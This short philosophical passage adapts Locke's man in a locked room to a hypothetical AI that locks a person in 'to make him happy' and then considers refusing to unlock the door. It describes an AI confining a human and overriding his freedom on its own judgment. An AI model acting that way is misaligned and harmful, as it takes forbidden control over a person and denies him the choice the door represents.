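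Locke describes a man who is locked in a room but stays there willingly. If an AI had locked him in to make him happy, it would have no good reason to refuse to unlock the door, since he would stay anyway. If it did refuse, it might expect him to change his mind.
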